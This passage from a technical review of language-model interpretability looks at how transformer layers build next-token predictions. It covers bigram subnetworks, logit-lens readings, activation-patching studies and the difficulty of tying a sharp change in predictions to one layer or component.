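The first layer is the exception in all these experiments, and it may supply a default prediction that later layers keep or change. The simplest default is a bigram prediction, which uses only the current token. For example, the bigram probabilities of " tea" and " coffee" after " of" don't depend on the text before " of".

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced surprisals (negative log-probabilities) that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The first feed-forward layer contained the largest share of these weights. Setting the whole subnetwork to zero made the full model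 repeat a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

The first layer also changes what the residual stream represents. The stream encodes the current token at the start of the model and the next token by the end. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the final ones and measured how much rotation the maps contained. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer reduced the median rotation still needed from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetwork reproduced this sharp change, but random subnetworks of the same size did not.

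If bigram statistics make " coffee" the default after " of", later layers would have to override it in the Kyoto prompt but could leave it alone in the Rome prompt. A push towards " tea" in the Kyoto prompt would then be enough, much as a push towards " an" overrides a default " a".

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar process as "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers rank frequent tokens highest because they have little information about the context, and later layers revise most of these guesses. The model settles on function words earlier than on content words or facts.

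In Balogh's measurements on GPT-2 Small, the correct token also first takes the lead at a wide range of depths. Balogh used a corrected version of the logit lens, which adjusts each layer's vectors before the unembedding. The correct token first takes the lead at the first layer in 6.2% of positions, at each of the next four layers in 1.2 to 1.4%, and at each of layers 7, 8 and 9 in about 6%. For example, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" takes the lead in the first layer, while "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the feed-forward part of layer 10. Balogh calls these events "lock-in", but the lead is not always permanent. By layer 9, the correct token has led at some depth in about 40% of positions, but it leads at layer 9 itself in only 34.9%, so in at least 5% of positions it took the lead and then lost it.

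There are two reasons for caution about the bigram account. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing the first layer's most important weights would probably ruin the predictions even if the model did not use a bigram default. Chang and Bergen also found that bigram subnetworks were concentrated in the first feed-forward layer in models with random weights, although those subnetworks were worse at bigram prediction. Their location may therefore partly reflect the architecture and the search method.

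### When information reaches the last position

A sharp change later in the model may mark the point where information from earlier tokens arrives. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Two months from March is". To change the month in the question, they added the average difference between two months' vectors to the residual stream at "March". This affected the answer mainly when they did it in the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the vector at the last position from one predicted month to another affected the answer mainly in the last third.

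Haim and McNamee interpret this as a transition from processing the context to forming a prediction. It may be partly because changing the information at "March" has little effect once attention has copied what is relevant to the last position. They also found that changing only the direction of the last position's vector was enough to shift the answer in late layers, while changing only its length had no effect. This is expected near the output, because the final normalisation removes differences in length. All these interventions used the same arithmetic task.

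In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) found an even sharper transition with questions about facts, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, Rana averaged the last position's vectors over all training questions to which the model gave that answer, then checked whether the vector for each new question was closest to the average for the model's eventual answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions for which it was rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Three other models had similar jumps between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers. But the jump was much smaller for sports than for countries, cities and languages, and Rana notes that trained classifiers show no such jump.

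For questions the models had answered wrongly, Rana then shifted the vector from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the depth, it corrected 83 to 97%, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Between the two, later shifts worked more often than earlier ones, so the answer does not become easy to control right at the jump.

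This may be because the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there before, though Rana has not tested that explanation. If so, attention delivers an answer that earlier layers have already recalled at the subject's tokens. The layer with the jump would then have no special role in choosing it.

### Ambiguous words

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the residual stream and next-token predictions of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B when ambiguous words such as "bank" and "mouse" each appeared in two contexts. The residual stream vectors differed most in the middle layers, but the predictions differed most in the last layers. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine distance between the vectors rose from 0.069 in early layers to 0.215 in middle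 layers, then fell to 0.167 in the last layers. The divergence between the predictions, measured with the logit lens, rose throughout, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5.

Late layers can separate two predictions even as the underlying vectors become more alike, because the logit difference depends only on the vector's component along $u_A - u_B$, while cosine distance depends on all directions.

When Scott and colleagues copied the vector from one context into the other, its influence grew steadily with depth. In GPT-2 Small, about 34% of the new top ten tokens were also in the source context's top ten when the copy came from an early layer, 78% when it came from a middle layer and 97% when it came from a late layer. The growth suggests a gradual process, but the late-layer overlap is bound to be high because the residual stream near the output almost completely determines the prediction.

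Some of the examples also can't test ambiguity. These models read from left to right, so in "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" contains nothing about the river. Any difference from "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" comes from the words before it, which hardly settle the meaning. Pairs such as "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear" avoid this problem. A final experiment zeroed the residual stream at one layer, which also removes everything earlier layers wrote, so the results do not isolate that layer's contribution.

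### "So" against "yet"

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) is the study that best separates the parts of a layer. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". The model has to answer "able" or "unable", and replacing "yet" with "so" reverses the correct answer. Other sentences used negative verbs such as "breaks rules", where "so" leads to "unable", to prevent the model from relying on the conjunction alone.

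In Llama, copying the residual stream at the last position from one sentence of a pair into the other flipped the answer when done at around layer 15 of 32 or later. But copying one feed-forward output at a time hardly changed the answer's probability. Copying attention outputs had clearer effects, in early to middle layers at the position of "so" or "yet" and in somewhat later layers at the last position.

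These results seem to favour attention, but they are also compatible with a gradual process. Suppose that layers 11 to 18 each add 0.25 to the lead of "able" in the "so" sentence and subtract 0.25 in the "yet" sentence, whatever is already in the stream, and that no other layer matters. "Able" then leads by 2 logits in the first sentence and trails by 2 in the second. Copying the stream from the "yet" run into the "so" run replaces everything up to that depth:

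| Copied after layer | Contributions from "yet" | Contributions from "so" | Final lead of "able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 × −0.25 | 6 × 0.25 | +1 |
| 14 | 4 × −0.25 | 4 × 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 × −0.25 | 3 × 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 18 | 8 × −0.25 | none | −2 |

The answer flips at layer 15, although this layer contributes no more than the others. Copying the output of layer 15 alone would reduce the lead only from +2 to +1.5. The flip shows that the layers up to that point have together written enough to change the answer. If layer 15 made the whole difference by itself, the final lead would stay at +2 for every copy that stopped before layer 15 and be −2 for every copy that included it. The answer would flip at layer 15 in both cases, but the size of the lead at each depth can distinguish them.

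The small effects of the feed-forward layers are evidence against a strong single-layer switch in this task. The layers could still make a difference together. Also, when the model is very confident, a moderate change in logits could barely change the probabilities that Bhattacharyya and Wein report.

They also found that the attention outputs of some layers nearly always favoured the same answer, whichever one was right. Those of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable", while those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favoured "able". Layer 15 is in the second group even though the answer flips there.

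### From a sharp change to a responsible layer

Suppose a study finds a real step in the logit difference at one layer. Before the layer, "able" leads by 1 in both sentences. After it, "able" leads by 3 in the "so" sentence and trails by 1 in the "yet" sentence. Here are three ways this could happen. Each cell gives the value for "so", then for "yet". The last two columns give the lead of "able" after an intervention on the feed-forward output.

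| | Attention adds | Feed-forward part adds | Output removed | Outputs exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention makes the difference | +2, −2 | 0, 0 | +3, −1 | +3, −1 |
| Feed-forward part amplifies | +0.5, −1.5 | +1.5, −0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 | +1, +1 |
| Feed-forward part switches | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | +1, +1 | −1, +3 |

A logit lens applied only after whole layers gives the same result in all three cases. Barez and colleagues make the general point that the lens is correlational, not causal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes finding where an answer becomes visible from finding which component writes it, and the latter requires the component's direct contribution. The decisive measurement is the feed-forward part's own contribution to the logit difference in both sentences, together with the number of answers that change when only that output is removed or exchanged. The studies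 of hard decision layers, settling ranks and answer averages do not include this measurement.

Even then, attention may already have selected the answer in a form that does not yet affect the logits, as seems to happen in Olmo 7B Instruct. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports that copying the residual stream after layer 24 changes which answer letter the model predicts, and attributes this mainly to attention. But the letter's logit increases most at layers 26 and 29, so someone using the logit lens would look for the choice in layers that are too late. Only tests that vary the feed-forward part's input can reveal such a selection.

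The logit lens can mislead about where a model makes a decision. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. Under the lens, the transformer's AUROC jumps from 0.111 to 0.973 in one attention block. The paper warns against concluding that the model makes its whole decision there, because the lens uses a final classifier that was fitted only to the last blocks' outputs. The low score also suggests that the information was already present before that block. An AUROC of 0.111 means that the lens ranked most pairs of examples the wrong way round, and reversing its output would give 0.889.
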